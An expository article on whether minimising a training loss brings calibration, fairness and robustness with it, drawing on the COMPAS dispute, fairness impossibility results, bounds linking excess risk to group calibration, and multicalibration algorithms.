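# Does good performance on a training objective carry over to fairness, robustness and calibration?

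## Training objectives and the other things wanted from a model

Machine learning produces programs that predict by fitting them to examples instead of writing out rules. The fitted program, or model, takes a description of a case (a patient's history, the pixels of a photograph, the start of a sentence) and returns a yes or no, a number, or a probability. Developers fit the model using a single quantity, the training objective or loss, which is larger for an example the further the prediction is from the truth. They adjust the model's internal numbers until the average loss over the examples is small.

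People who use the model usually want more than that. They may want it to treat groups of people fairly, or to keep working on photographs from a different camera. A wanted property that the training objective leaves out is a desideratum. Researchers disagree about whether good performance on the objective brings such properties along with it, or carries over to them. ("Transfer learning", the reuse of a trained model on a new task, is a separate subject with a confusingly similar name.)

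### Checking the loss on held-out data

The average loss on the training examples is the empirical risk. Users care about the true risk, the average loss over all the cases that the same source could produce, which nobody can compute exactly without having all those cases. The two can differ greatly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) describes a method that predicts a house's price by copying the price of the most similar house in its records. It is exactly right for every house in those records, but that does not help someone price a house that has not sold yet. A model that fits chance patterns in its training data in this way is overfitted.

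The standard check is to split the data, fit the model on one part (the training set) and measure its loss on the other (the test set). There is also a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a procedure picks one model out of |F| candidates using n independent examples, and the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

true risk ≤ empirical risk + √[(ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

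With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.029. So if a model errs on 7% of its training examples, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 10%. This guarantee applies only to the loss, and only on new examples from the same source.

### Proper losses and excess risk

Some losses bring one desideratum, honest probabilities, much closer than others do. Say an event has true probability p and the model gives it probability q. Squared loss is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so

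expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term of the second line does not depend on q, and the second term is zero only when q = p. The expected loss is therefore smallest when the model gives the true probability, and a loss with this property is called proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call the loss strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Under the name cross-entropy, it is the usual objective for training language models.

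Absolute loss, the distance between q and the outcome, is not proper, although it looks just as sensible, as an exercise in Shalizi's teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) shows. If p is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute loss of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.30. A developer who trained on absolute loss would get overconfident forecasts. Under squared loss, the forecast of 0.7 has the lower expected loss, at 0.21 compared with 0.30.

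That 0.21 is unavoidable, since the event is partly chance. Excess risk is a model's true risk minus the risk of the best possible predictor. For the forecast of 1, it is 0.09. Developers can estimate true risk from a test set, but Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) point out in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that experimental data do not generally reveal excess risk, because the lowest possible loss is unknown. A test loss of 0.21 could come from a perfect forecaster of a noisy event or a poor forecaster of a predictable one.

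Propriety also doesn't determine how to rank forecasts that miss the truth, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper losses can disagree about which of two such forecasts, and so which model, is better, however much data there is. For example, if an event has a true probability of 10%, squared loss favours a forecast of 1% over one of 25% (excess risk 0.008 against 0.023). Logarithmic loss favours the 25% forecast (0.07 against 0.14), because it grows without limit as the forecast probability of something that then happens approaches zero.

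### Properties outside the objective

A model is calibrated if, among all cases it gives probability p, the event happens a share p of the time. For example, snow falls on 90% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance of snow. Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In a town where it snows on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to have snow.

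The fairness criteria concern groups of people. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort the many proposed criteria into three families in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*.

- Group calibration is calibration within each group: of the men with a repayment score of 0.7, 70% repay, and so do 70% of the women with that score. A University of Toronto course page puts it as "A 7 out of 10 is a 7 out of 10, whoever you are." The closely related criterion of sufficiency asks only that group membership add nothing to the score as a predictor of the outcome.
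- Separation means that people with the same true outcome get the same distribution of scores whatever their group. For yes-or-no decisions this comes down to equal error rates: a lender refuses 10% of the men and 10% of the women who would have repaid, and approves equal shares of the men and women who would not.
- Independence means that scores have the same distribution in every group, whatever the outcomes: the lender approves 60% of men and 60% of women.

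The remaining two properties concern inputs. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data from a different source than the training data, as when an x-ray model trained on one hospital's films is tested on films from another hospital's machines. Test data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution. Adversarial robustness means staying correct when someone changes an input slightly in the way most likely to cause an error. Rudin and Carlson mention that changing a single pixel can make some image classifiers err, and that a small sticker on a stop sign can fool a self-driving car's vision system.

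### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

An invented example shows how much an accuracy figure can omit. Two classifiers predict which of 1,000 released prisoners the police will rearrest within two years. Groups A and B each contain 500 of these people, of whom 250 are rearrested and 250 are not. A false positive is a person who the classifier predicts will be rearrested but who is not. A group's false positive rate is its number of false positives divided by the 250 people in the group who are not rearrested.

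| | Group A: false positives | Group A: missed | Group B: false positives | Group B: missed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 25 (10%) | 25 (10%) | 25 (10%) | 25 (10%) | 900 |
| Second classifier | 5 (2%) | 45 (18%) | 45 (18%) | 5 (2%) | 900 |

Both classifiers classify 900 people correctly, 450 of the 500 in each group, and each makes 50 false positives. Yet under the second classifier, a law-abiding member of group B is nine times as likely to be falsely flagged as a law-abiding member of group A. If the training objective were the number of errors, it would give a developer no reason to prefer either classifier.

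The first classifier also happens to satisfy independence, flagging 250 people in each group, and 90% of its flags are correct in both groups. It can meet all these criteria at once because the two groups have the same rearrest rate. When the rates differ, the fairness criteria generally conflict.

This example depends on having 100 errors to distribute. If all 100 were false positives in one group, the two groups' false positive rates would differ by 40 percentage points, the largest possible gap. With only five errors, the gap could not exceed two points. A low enough loss can therefore guarantee a property such as similar false positive rates, at least where such a low loss is attainable.

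### Two expectations

Rudin and Carlson argue that anyone who wants a special property such as fairness, robustness or trustworthy probabilities has to specify it as a goal and pursue it during training, when choosing among models, or by correction afterwards. Training methods are good at minimising the loss, they write, but "they only minimize this metric". One reason this matters is that historical data often contain bias, so a hiring model can fit past decisions well and repeat their faults. Another is that the metric may be a poor guide to the decision. A screening test that catches 99% of cancers and clears 99% of healthy people is useful, but if fewer than 1% of people have cancer, declaring everyone healthy is more accurate.

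They also trained three kinds of model on images of handwritten digits after shuffling 20% of the labels, and none of the three gave confidence levels that matched its accuracy without later adjustment. One was logistic regression, whose standard objective is logarithmic loss, so a proper loss did not produce calibration here. Propriety concerns the ideal minimum of the loss, which a model fitted to finite data may not reach. These cases show that a property can fail to appear by itself, but they are not enough on their own to support the word "must".

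Experience with large numbers of models supports the opposite expectation, that better models are better on most counts. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states that models that do better on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which developers competed through the 2010s, also do better elsewhere. Researchers built another dataset, ImageNot, to match ImageNet in size but otherwise resemble it as little as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracy figures generally do not carry over, even between similar datasets. These findings concern only accuracy on different sets of pictures, which is a narrower matter than fairness or calibration.

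In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 language models from 12 organisations on 16 core tasks and found strong correlations between accuracy, robustness and fairness. They measured robustness as worst-case accuracy under changes such as typing errors, and fairness as worst-case accuracy under changes such as a switch of dialect. These measures differ from the adversarial robustness and separation defined above. Some correlation is close to automatic, since a model that cannot answer a cleanly typed question will seldom answer the same question when it contains typos.

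In one exception, the third most accurate model on a set of questions about stories fell from 72.6% to 38.9% accuracy when the researchers altered the text. Calibration followed no single pattern. More accurate models were better calibrated on one multiple-choice test, OpenBookQA, but worse calibrated on another, HellaSwag.

### Three meanings of "carry over"

Part of the disagreement comes from running together three different claims.

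One way to show that a property carries over is to prove that any model with low enough loss, or low enough excess risk, has it. The bound on false positive rates above is a very simple example. Liu and colleagues prove a more useful result, that a model's departure from group calibration is at most a multiple of the square root of its excess risk. Such a theorem applies to every model that meets its conditions, however the developer produced the model, but it is hard to know whether a real model meets them.

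Another is a correlation across many existing models, where those with lower loss or higher accuracy tend to have more of the property. Liang and colleagues found a correlation of this kind. It helps a buyer who must choose among finished models and can measure only accuracy.

The last is an effect: if a developer takes one model and lowers its loss, the property improves. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a definition that makes this precise. Let ψ be a training recipe (the data, the design of the network, the settings), a some change to it, and y an outcome such as robustness. The effect of the change is

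E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it, for the same recipe. By this definition there is no such thing as lowering the loss and doing nothing else. A developer lowers it by adding data, enlarging the network or training for longer, and two changes that lower it equally may affect robustness differently.

A correlation between two quantities across models does not show that one affects the other, because something else may cause both. König and colleagues' main example is calendar time. Newer models need much less computing to reach a given benchmark score, but their newer designs may not be the reason, because the training data changed over the same years, and evidence suggests that developers increasingly tune the data to resemble the benchmarks. Liang and colleagues' results may contain a similar case. The model that ranked first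 on accuracy, robustness and fairness had gone through instruction tuning, a further stage of training on following instructions. So had another model, which ranked in the top three on each measure although it was less than a tenth the size of one of its rivals. If instruction tuning raises all three scores, it produces a correlation among them whether or not accuracy affects the other two.

Training a model for longer can raise its accuracy but lower its robustness, even when the two are positively correlated across models. Suppose two laboratories each train a model and then train it for longer. The first laboratory's model goes from 60% to 64% accuracy while its robustness score falls from 40 to 38. The second's goes from 80% to 84% while its robustness score falls from 60 to 58. Across the four models, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is still 0.96, because the second laboratory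 has better data, which raises both scores.

The direct way to measure the effect of a change is to train the model twice, with and without it, but hardly anyone can afford to do this with the largest models. Researchers instead experiment on small models and extrapolate. This works well for the loss. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the computing. König and colleagues report mixed results for benchmark scores, which people use to measure most of the other properties they want from a model.

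## Income and reoffending scores: which kinds of fairness follow from low loss

When developers fit a risk score by minimising its loss and do nothing else to make it fair, it tends to satisfy group calibration but violate separation and independence. The conflict between these criteria drew wide attention in 2016, in a dispute over a score that American courts were using.

### The dispute over COMPAS

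COMPAS, a tool then sold by the company Northpointe, uses a defendant's answers to a questionnaire to produce a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters counted a score of 5 or more as a higher-risk rating and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Their counts give these figures:

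| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Had a higher-risk rating | 59% | 35% |
| Had a higher-risk rating, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Had a low rating, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk rating | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those with a low rating | 35% | 29% |

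ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated higher-risk. Northpointe rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that defendants rated higher-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups (63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants). ProPublica replied that the tool looks very different to defendants, particularly those it wrongly marks as future criminals.

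ProPublica tested separation and Northpointe tested something close to group calibration, so both could be right about the numbers. However, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how the reporters assembled their data, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the last two rows of the table, but it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its case.

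These rates matter to defendants if a rating affects their punishment. Suppose judges added ten months to the sentence of everyone with a higher-risk rating. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would then serve 2.1 months more on average than white defendants, which is ten months times the 21-point difference in false positive rates. Chouldechova (2017) derives this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

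### Why no score could have satisfied both sides

Chouldechova also shows that simple arithmetic ties the two sides' findings together. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who do. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate).

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. With the reoffending rates in ProPublica's data, the tool's false positive rate has to be 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained even with a much higher cut-off between low and higher risk than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

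*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that are probabilities. It considers three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same base rate (the share of people with the outcome). A score can approximately meet them only if it is close to one of those two cases. The result holds whether a program or a judge produces the scores.

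The proof is short in the version that Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) give in *On Fairness and Calibration*. In a group with base rate μ, let a be the average score of people without the outcome and 1 − b the average score of people with it. A perfect predictor has a = b = 0. If the score is calibrated within the group, the group's average score equals its base rate:

μ(1 − b) + (1 − μ)a = μ, and therefore b = a(1 − μ)/μ.

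A group with a base rate of 50% must have b = a, and one with a base rate of 40% must have b = 1.5a. The same a and b can satisfy both equations only if a and b are zero.

### Low loss brings group calibration

The impossibility results don't show which criterion a developer gets by minimising the loss alone. To find out, Liu and colleagues measure departures from calibration in two ways. Below, f is the score, Y is the outcome (1 or 0), A is the group and E is an average over people.

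calibration gap = E |f − E[Y | f, A]|
sufficiency gap = E |E[Y | f] − E[Y | f, A]|

The calibration gap compares a person's score with the outcome rate among people in the same group with the same score. The sufficiency gap compares that group's rate with the rate among everyone with that score. If 50% of people with a score of 0.6 reoffend in both groups, they add to the calibration gap but not to the sufficiency gap.

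For any model and any grouping, Liu and colleagues prove that both gaps are at most

4 √(excess risk / κ),

where κ is a constant that depends on the loss. It is 1 for squared loss and about 2.9 for logarithmic loss measured in bits. Under squared loss, an excess risk of 0.0001 therefore keeps both gaps to 0.04 or less.

For squared loss, let f* be the best possible predictor, which gives everyone the true outcome rate for people with their features and their group. The excess risk of f is then the average of (f − f*)². Among members of one group who share a score, the outcome rate is the average of f*, so it differs from the score by the average of f* − f, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. The calibration gap is therefore at most the average distance between f and f*, which is at most the square root of the average squared distance. An excess risk of 0.0001 thus limits the calibration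 gap to 0.01. The same argument without the split by group shows that the outcome rate among everyone with a given score is also within 0.01 of that score on average. The sufficiency gap compares these two outcome rates, which are therefore at most 0.02 apart on average. Liu and colleagues use a longer argument, which gives a looser factor of 4.

The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups, because a model can be badly wrong about 1% of people without much effect on its average loss. For a group that makes up a share π of the population, the bound is 2√(excess risk / πκ). With the same excess risk of 0.0001, this comes to 0.028 for half the population, 0.063 for a tenth and 0.20 for a hundredth. A better proof can't remove the square root, because Liu and colleagues construct a prediction problem in which the excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples,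 but the gaps shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. A hundred times more data then makes the gaps only ten times smaller, which is one reason that calibration over very many groups needs separate methods.

The theorem also sets a demanding benchmark, because f* uses group membership even when f does not. Under squared loss, the excess risk has three parts: the error from having limited data, the error from using too simple a model, and the error from leaving out any information that group membership adds to the features. More data reduces only the first part. Suppose two equally large groups have identical features, but 70% of one group and 30% of the other have the outcome. The best score that ignores group membership is 50% for everyone. Its excess risk is 0.04 and its calibration gap is 0.20, however many examples the developer collects.

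Something like this may have happened with COMPAS and gender. ProPublica found that, among people with high-risk scores, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets. The first, UCI Adult, has 14 features for 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the data and compared groups within each tenth of the score range. When the model used all the features, its scores were calibrated by gender and race. Without the group variable, calibration was only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped at every score level. The intervals also overlapped at most or all levels for groups defined by age, education or working hours, and for combinations of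 race and gender.

Overlapping intervals are a lenient test, especially for small groups, whose intervals are wide. Logistic regression also has a built-in advantage, because if group membership is a feature and the weights are not penalized, fitting the model makes each group's average score equal its outcome rate in the training data. Training the model repeatedly on different amounts of data gave a more convincing result. As the number of examples grew, the loss and the sufficiency gap fell together, and the gap for race approached zero. Giving the model fewer features raised both the loss and the gap. Because these experiments changed the training directly, they are evidence of an effect and not only of a correlation across models.

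The second dataset has seven features for 7,214 of the Broward County defendants. Here the sufficiency gap for race also shrank with more data, but the gap for gender stayed at about 0.03. These estimates are noisier because the dataset has about a sixth as many people as Adult.

### Low loss does not bring separation or independence

On the same Broward data, the separation gap for race settled at about 0.05 and did not shrink with more examples. This gap is the average distance, among people with the same outcome, between a group's average score and everyone's average score. The independence gap makes the same comparison without regard to the outcome. Liu and colleagues prove that

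separation gap ≥ C × Q − 2√(excess risk / κ)
independence gap ≥ Q − 2√(excess risk / κ).

Q is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall rate. C is the share of the variation in outcomes that even the best predictor cannot explain.

Take two equally large groups with base rates of 65% and 35%, and suppose that the best possible squared loss is 0.20. Then Q is 0.15. The outcomes split evenly overall, so their variance is 0.25 and C is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. The best predictor has a separation gap of at least 0.12 and an independence gap of 0.15. A model with an excess risk of 0.0001 has a separation gap of at least 0.10 and an independence gap of at least 0.13. A worse model can have smaller gaps, since both lower bounds fall as the excess risk rises. When base rates differ, the best predictor satisfies separation only if perfect prediction is possible, so that C is zero.

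### An accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace these inequalities with an equation. They assume that the score is globally calibrated, meaning calibrated over the whole population but not necessarily within each group. Let G be 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other. They define

miscalibration = E[Cov(Y, G | f)]
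error imbalance = E[Cov(f, G | Y)].

Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Miscalibration is positive if, among people with the same score, the first group has the outcome more often. Error imbalance is positive if, among people with the same outcome, the first group has higher scores. Both are averages that give more weight to scores or outcomes that many people share and that occur in both groups.

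The derivation uses the law of total covariance, which splits a covariance into an average part within categories and a part between them. Splitting Cov(Y, G) by score, and using global calibration, gives

Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration + Cov(f, G).

Splitting Cov(f, G) by outcome gives

Cov(f, G) = error imbalance + Cov(E[f | Y], E[G | Y]).

Now let D be the first group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Let m be the average score of people with the outcome minus the average score of people without it. Because Y takes only two values, Cov(Y, G) = Var(Y) × D and the last term above is Var(Y) × m × D. Putting these together,

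miscalibration + error imbalance = Var(Y) × (1 − m) × D.

For a globally calibrated score, m equals Var(f)/Var(Y), and the mean squared error equals Var(Y) − Var(f). The right-hand side therefore simplifies:

miscalibration + error imbalance = mean squared error × D.

Elzayn and Goldin call this total the unfairness budget. The impossibility theorem follows, because the two kinds of unfairness can both be zero only if the error is zero or the groups have equal base rates.

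In the example with base rates of 65% and 35%, the first group makes up 65% of the people with the outcome and 35% of those without it, so D is 0.30. A score with a mean squared error of 0.20 has total unfairness of 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060. If the error falls to 0.15, the total falls to 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. Suppose that the score is calibrated within each group and that the gap in average scores between the groups is the same for people with and without the outcome. A total of 0.060 then means that members of the first group score 26 percentage points higher on average than members of the other group with the same outcome, and a total of 0.045 means a gap of 20 points.

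The identity also applies to yes-or-no ratings if each person's score is the overall outcome rate for their rating. In ProPublica's counts for black and white defendants, these scores are 62% for higher risk and 32% for low risk, and their mean squared error is 0.226. D is 0.116, so error imbalance (0.0147) and miscalibration (0.0116) add up to 0.0263.

The miscalibration is surprisingly large, given Northpointe's defence. About two thirds of it comes from the low ratings. Among defendants rated low, 35% of black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. Merging ten scores into two ratings probably explains part of this gap. White defendants' scores were concentrated near the bottom of the scale, so white defendants rated low were, on average, less likely to reoffend than black defendants rated low. Chouldechova found that the ten separate scores were approximately calibrated by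 race.

Elzayn and Goldin trained new models on the COMPAS data, Adult and two sets of banking records. They used four kinds of model, left out the group variable and recalibrated each model's scores. As they added features, error and total unfairness fell together, close to the line the identity predicts. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly shows that it holds well enough with samples of ordinary size.

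Their second experiment is more informative, because it tested existing methods for making models fairer. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. They also tended to lower accuracy, which increased the total. Penalising error imbalance more heavily during training reduced it, but miscalibration grew by more. On COMPAS, reducing the imbalance among people who reoffended reversed the direction of the imbalance among people who did not.

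### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Elzayn and Goldin argue that accuracy and fairness are complements, since better accuracy reduces total unfairness, whereas much of the research on fair prediction describes a trade-off between them. Their argument seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' proof that separation violations persist, and can grow, as a model approaches the best predictor. But a model can become more accurate in two ways, which affect fairness differently.

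One way is to make better use of the same features. Suppose a score in the running example has a squared error of 0.21, which is 0.01 above the best possible. Its total unfairness is 0.063, which might consist of 0.020 of miscalibration and 0.043 of error imbalance. If the developer trains it until it matches the best predictor, the total falls by 5%, to 0.060. But the best predictor is calibrated within groups, so all of the remaining unfairness is error imbalance, which has risen by 40%.

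The other way is to find more informative features. If these reduce the best possible error from 0.20 to 0.15, the best predictor's error imbalance falls from 0.060 to 0.045. For two groups, Liu and colleagues' lower bound on the best predictor's separation gap is exactly twice Elzayn and Goldin's total. Doubling the COMPAS total of 0.0263 gives 0.053, close to the gap of 0.05 that Liu and colleagues found for race. The comparison is rough because their data include defendants of other races and they fitted their own model.

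So accuracy still trades off against any one criterion that the best predictor violates. Rearranging Liu and colleagues' inequalities gives the minimum excess risk needed to meet each criterion. In the running example, this is 0.0036 for closing the separation gap and 0.0056 for closing the independence gap. Both are small compared with the unavoidable loss of 0.20, although the actual excess risk could be much higher. If the adjusted score is still globally calibrated, closing the separation gap also makes miscalibration equal to the whole budget, which is now at least 0.061.

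A developer can also keep calibration and equalise only one type of error, such as the average score of people who do not reoffend. Pleiss and colleagues show that, if the existing scores cannot be improved, the best way to do this is to withhold information at random. In the group with the lower error, the developer replaces the scores of randomly chosen people with the group's average. This makes the predictions worse for that group without improving them for the other. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to choosing at random whose information to ignore, especially in medicine and criminal justice.

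Total unfairness alone is not enough to judge a model, because violations in opposite directions cancel. When two groups have equal base rates, the total is always zero, but a poor score can still have an error imbalance of 0.05 against one group and miscalibration of −0.05. The assumption of global calibration can also fail, particularly when a developer uses the score on a different population. The identity applies to two groups and assumes the recorded outcomes are correct.

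The link to accuracy is looser when the outcome is a quantity such as income rather than a yes or no. Total unfairness then depends on whether the errors are concentrated at outcome levels where one group is over-represented, so a more accurate model can have a larger total. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the impossibility does not hold. Outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the only feature is whether the outcome is above one half. The score is 0.25 for people in the lower half and 0.75 for people in the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. This imperfect score is calibrated within both groups and gives people with the same outcome the same score, although the groups' average outcomes differ. The impossibility holds again if two conditions are both met: one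 group's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome, and average predictions do not change faster than the outcomes themselves.

### A test on deep networks

Liu and colleagues' theorem covers neural networks as well as logistic regression, but it helps only if the network's excess risk is low. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) examined the winner of a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. The winning entry combines 18 types of network. To measure how well it ranks images, the researchers first estimated the probability that it gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random harmless lesion. This was 0.949 overall on 10,982 images. Among people under 50, it was 0.955 for women and 0.931 for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between women and men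 was not significant among older patients either.

The researchers then used a test that searches for subgroups whose predicted risk is too high or too low. It found both kinds of error, with much stronger evidence for overestimates. Apart from predicted risk, age was the most important factor in identifying the miscalibrated patients.

This result does not contradict the theorem. The competition scored entries on ranking, and halving every predicted probability would leave the ranking unchanged, so an entry could win with poor probabilities and a high excess risk. The winning team also added images from earlier years to make up for the shortage of melanomas, which may have made the networks overestimate the probability of cancer. The researchers set the calibration test's tolerance to zero, so with enough images it could detect a trivial departure from calibration, and its result does not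 show how large the departure was.

Dominique and colleagues tested two individual networks from the winning entry. Age was no longer a leading factor in the overestimates of the network that received patient details such as age as well as the image. That fits the theorem's requirement that the features reveal the group. On a second dataset, of 603 images from a New York cancer centre, age was again the leading factor for both networks, including the one given patient details.

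## One predictor for many groups and many losses

Liu and colleagues' bound on a group's calibration is useful only if the group is fairly large and the model is close to the best possible predictor. Both conditions may fail when there are thousands of groups and the best predictor is too complicated to learn. Multicalibration is a way to get calibration on all those groups anyway.

### Calibration on overlapping groups

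Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. One of their examples is a lender that puts little effort into modeling a disadvantaged community and gives everyone there the same low score. Suppose half of the community is certain to repay and half is certain not to. A score of 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated within the community, but it is unfair to those who would repay, particularly if the lender could identify them from their files.

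Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration on subgroups too. A predictor is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if, within each group, the people who get the same prediction v have an average true probability within α of v. The definition allows up to a fraction α of each group's members to be left out. The collection might contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, that makes 77,520 groups, and each person belongs to thousands of them. The collection can't contain every possible set of people, because calibration on all of them would amount to perfect prediction, which nobody can learn from a limited sample.

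Adjusting the predictions separately for each group doesn't work when groups overlap. Suppose a hospital has four equally large sets of patients, with these rates of readmission:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 50% | 30% |
| Younger patients | 30% | 10% |

A score of 30% for every patient is calibrated overall. Recalibrating by age gives older patients 40%, and recalibrating by clinic gives clinic A's patients 40%. Older patients at clinic A get 40% either way, although their true rate is 50%.

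### Patching the predictions

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm makes small corrections until no group needs one:

1. Start by giving everyone a prediction of 50%, or start from an existing model's predictions.
2. Take each group in turn and sort its members into narrow bands by their current prediction. Skip any band with very few members.
3. In each remaining band, compare the average prediction with the outcome rate in the data. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, add the difference to the prediction of every group member in the band, cutting off at 0 and 1.
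4. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing. Then replace all the predictions in each band with their average.

In the hospital example, the algorithm starts with a prediction of 30% for every patient. It first corrects by age, which raises the prediction to 40% for older patients and lowers it to 20% for younger ones. When it reaches clinic A, the patients there with a prediction of 40% are the older ones, and half of them are readmitted, so it raises their prediction to 50%. Three more patches make every prediction correct.

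This process ends because every patch brings the predictions closer to the truth on average, even when a patch for one group makes them worse for another. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a short proof in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*.

Let f be the prediction, y the outcome (1 or 0) and L the average squared loss. Let c be a test function with values between −1 and 1, which may depend on a person's features and prediction. For a group, c is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Define

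β = E[c × (y − f)].

For a group, this is its share of the population times the average amount by which its predictions are too low. Now correct the predictions from f to f + βc. The new loss is

E[(y − f − βc)²] = L(f) − 2β E[c(y − f)] + β² E[c²]
= L(f) − 2β² + β² E[c²]
≤ L(f) − β²,

because c² is at most 1. Cutting the new predictions off at 0 and 1 can only bring them closer to the outcome. So if a test function correlates with the errors by 0.1, the correction lowers the squared loss by at least 0.01. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 100 corrections of that size.

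The lemma understates the gain for small groups. If a tenth of the population has predictions that are 20 percentage points too low, β is 0.02 and the lemma guarantees a reduction in loss of at least 0.0004. The patching algorithm adds the full 20 points to their predictions, which lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004.

Unlike separation, multicalibration therefore barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can make any model α-multicalibrated while raising its mean squared distance from the true probabilities by less than 6α. They also prove that if doing so changes the model's predictions a lot, the changes are improvements.

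The main practical difficulty is overfitting. Each patch changes the bands, so later checks depend on earlier ones. A developer who keeps checking against the same examples will start to fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with methods from differential privacy, which restrict how much each answer can depend on any single example. The number of examples they need then grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although the running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. To make predictions for new people, the developer stores the patches as a list of rules and applies them in order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

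A multicalibrated predictor can still have unequal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. If a genetic testing company equalised false positive rates, it could understate the risk for its Ashkenazi customers. Multicalibration instead requires the company to look for differences in risk within each population. The researchers accept that it offers little protection if the data contain few members of a group or lack the features that distinguish them, and that past discrimination may justify preferential treatment.

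### When minimising the loss is enough

The patching algorithm searches for miscalibrated groups and enlarges the model with every patch. Developers usually do neither when they train a neural network. They minimise the loss for a network of fixed size. Błasiok and colleagues prove that minimising the loss this way also produces multicalibration for most network sizes.

Let a network's size be its number of nodes, the simple units that compute its output. Choose a size k for the test functions and a small number α. Then for all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes, any network whose squared loss is within ε of the lowest possible for its size satisfies

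|β| ≤ √(α + ε)

for every test function that a network of k nodes can compute.

The result follows from the lemma. Suppose a network f with n nodes has errors that correlate with such a test function c by β. The corrected predictor is a network with n + k + 2 nodes: n to compute f, k to compute c and two for the cut-offs. Its loss is at least β² lower than that of f. So if f was within ε of the best loss for its size, adding k + 2 nodes lowers the best achievable loss by at least β² − ε. The best achievable loss starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, so among sizes spaced k + 2 apart, it can drop by more than α at most 1/α times. There are k + 2 such sequences of sizes, so at most (k + 2)/α sizes have a drop that large. At every other size the drop is at most α, so β² is at most α + ε.

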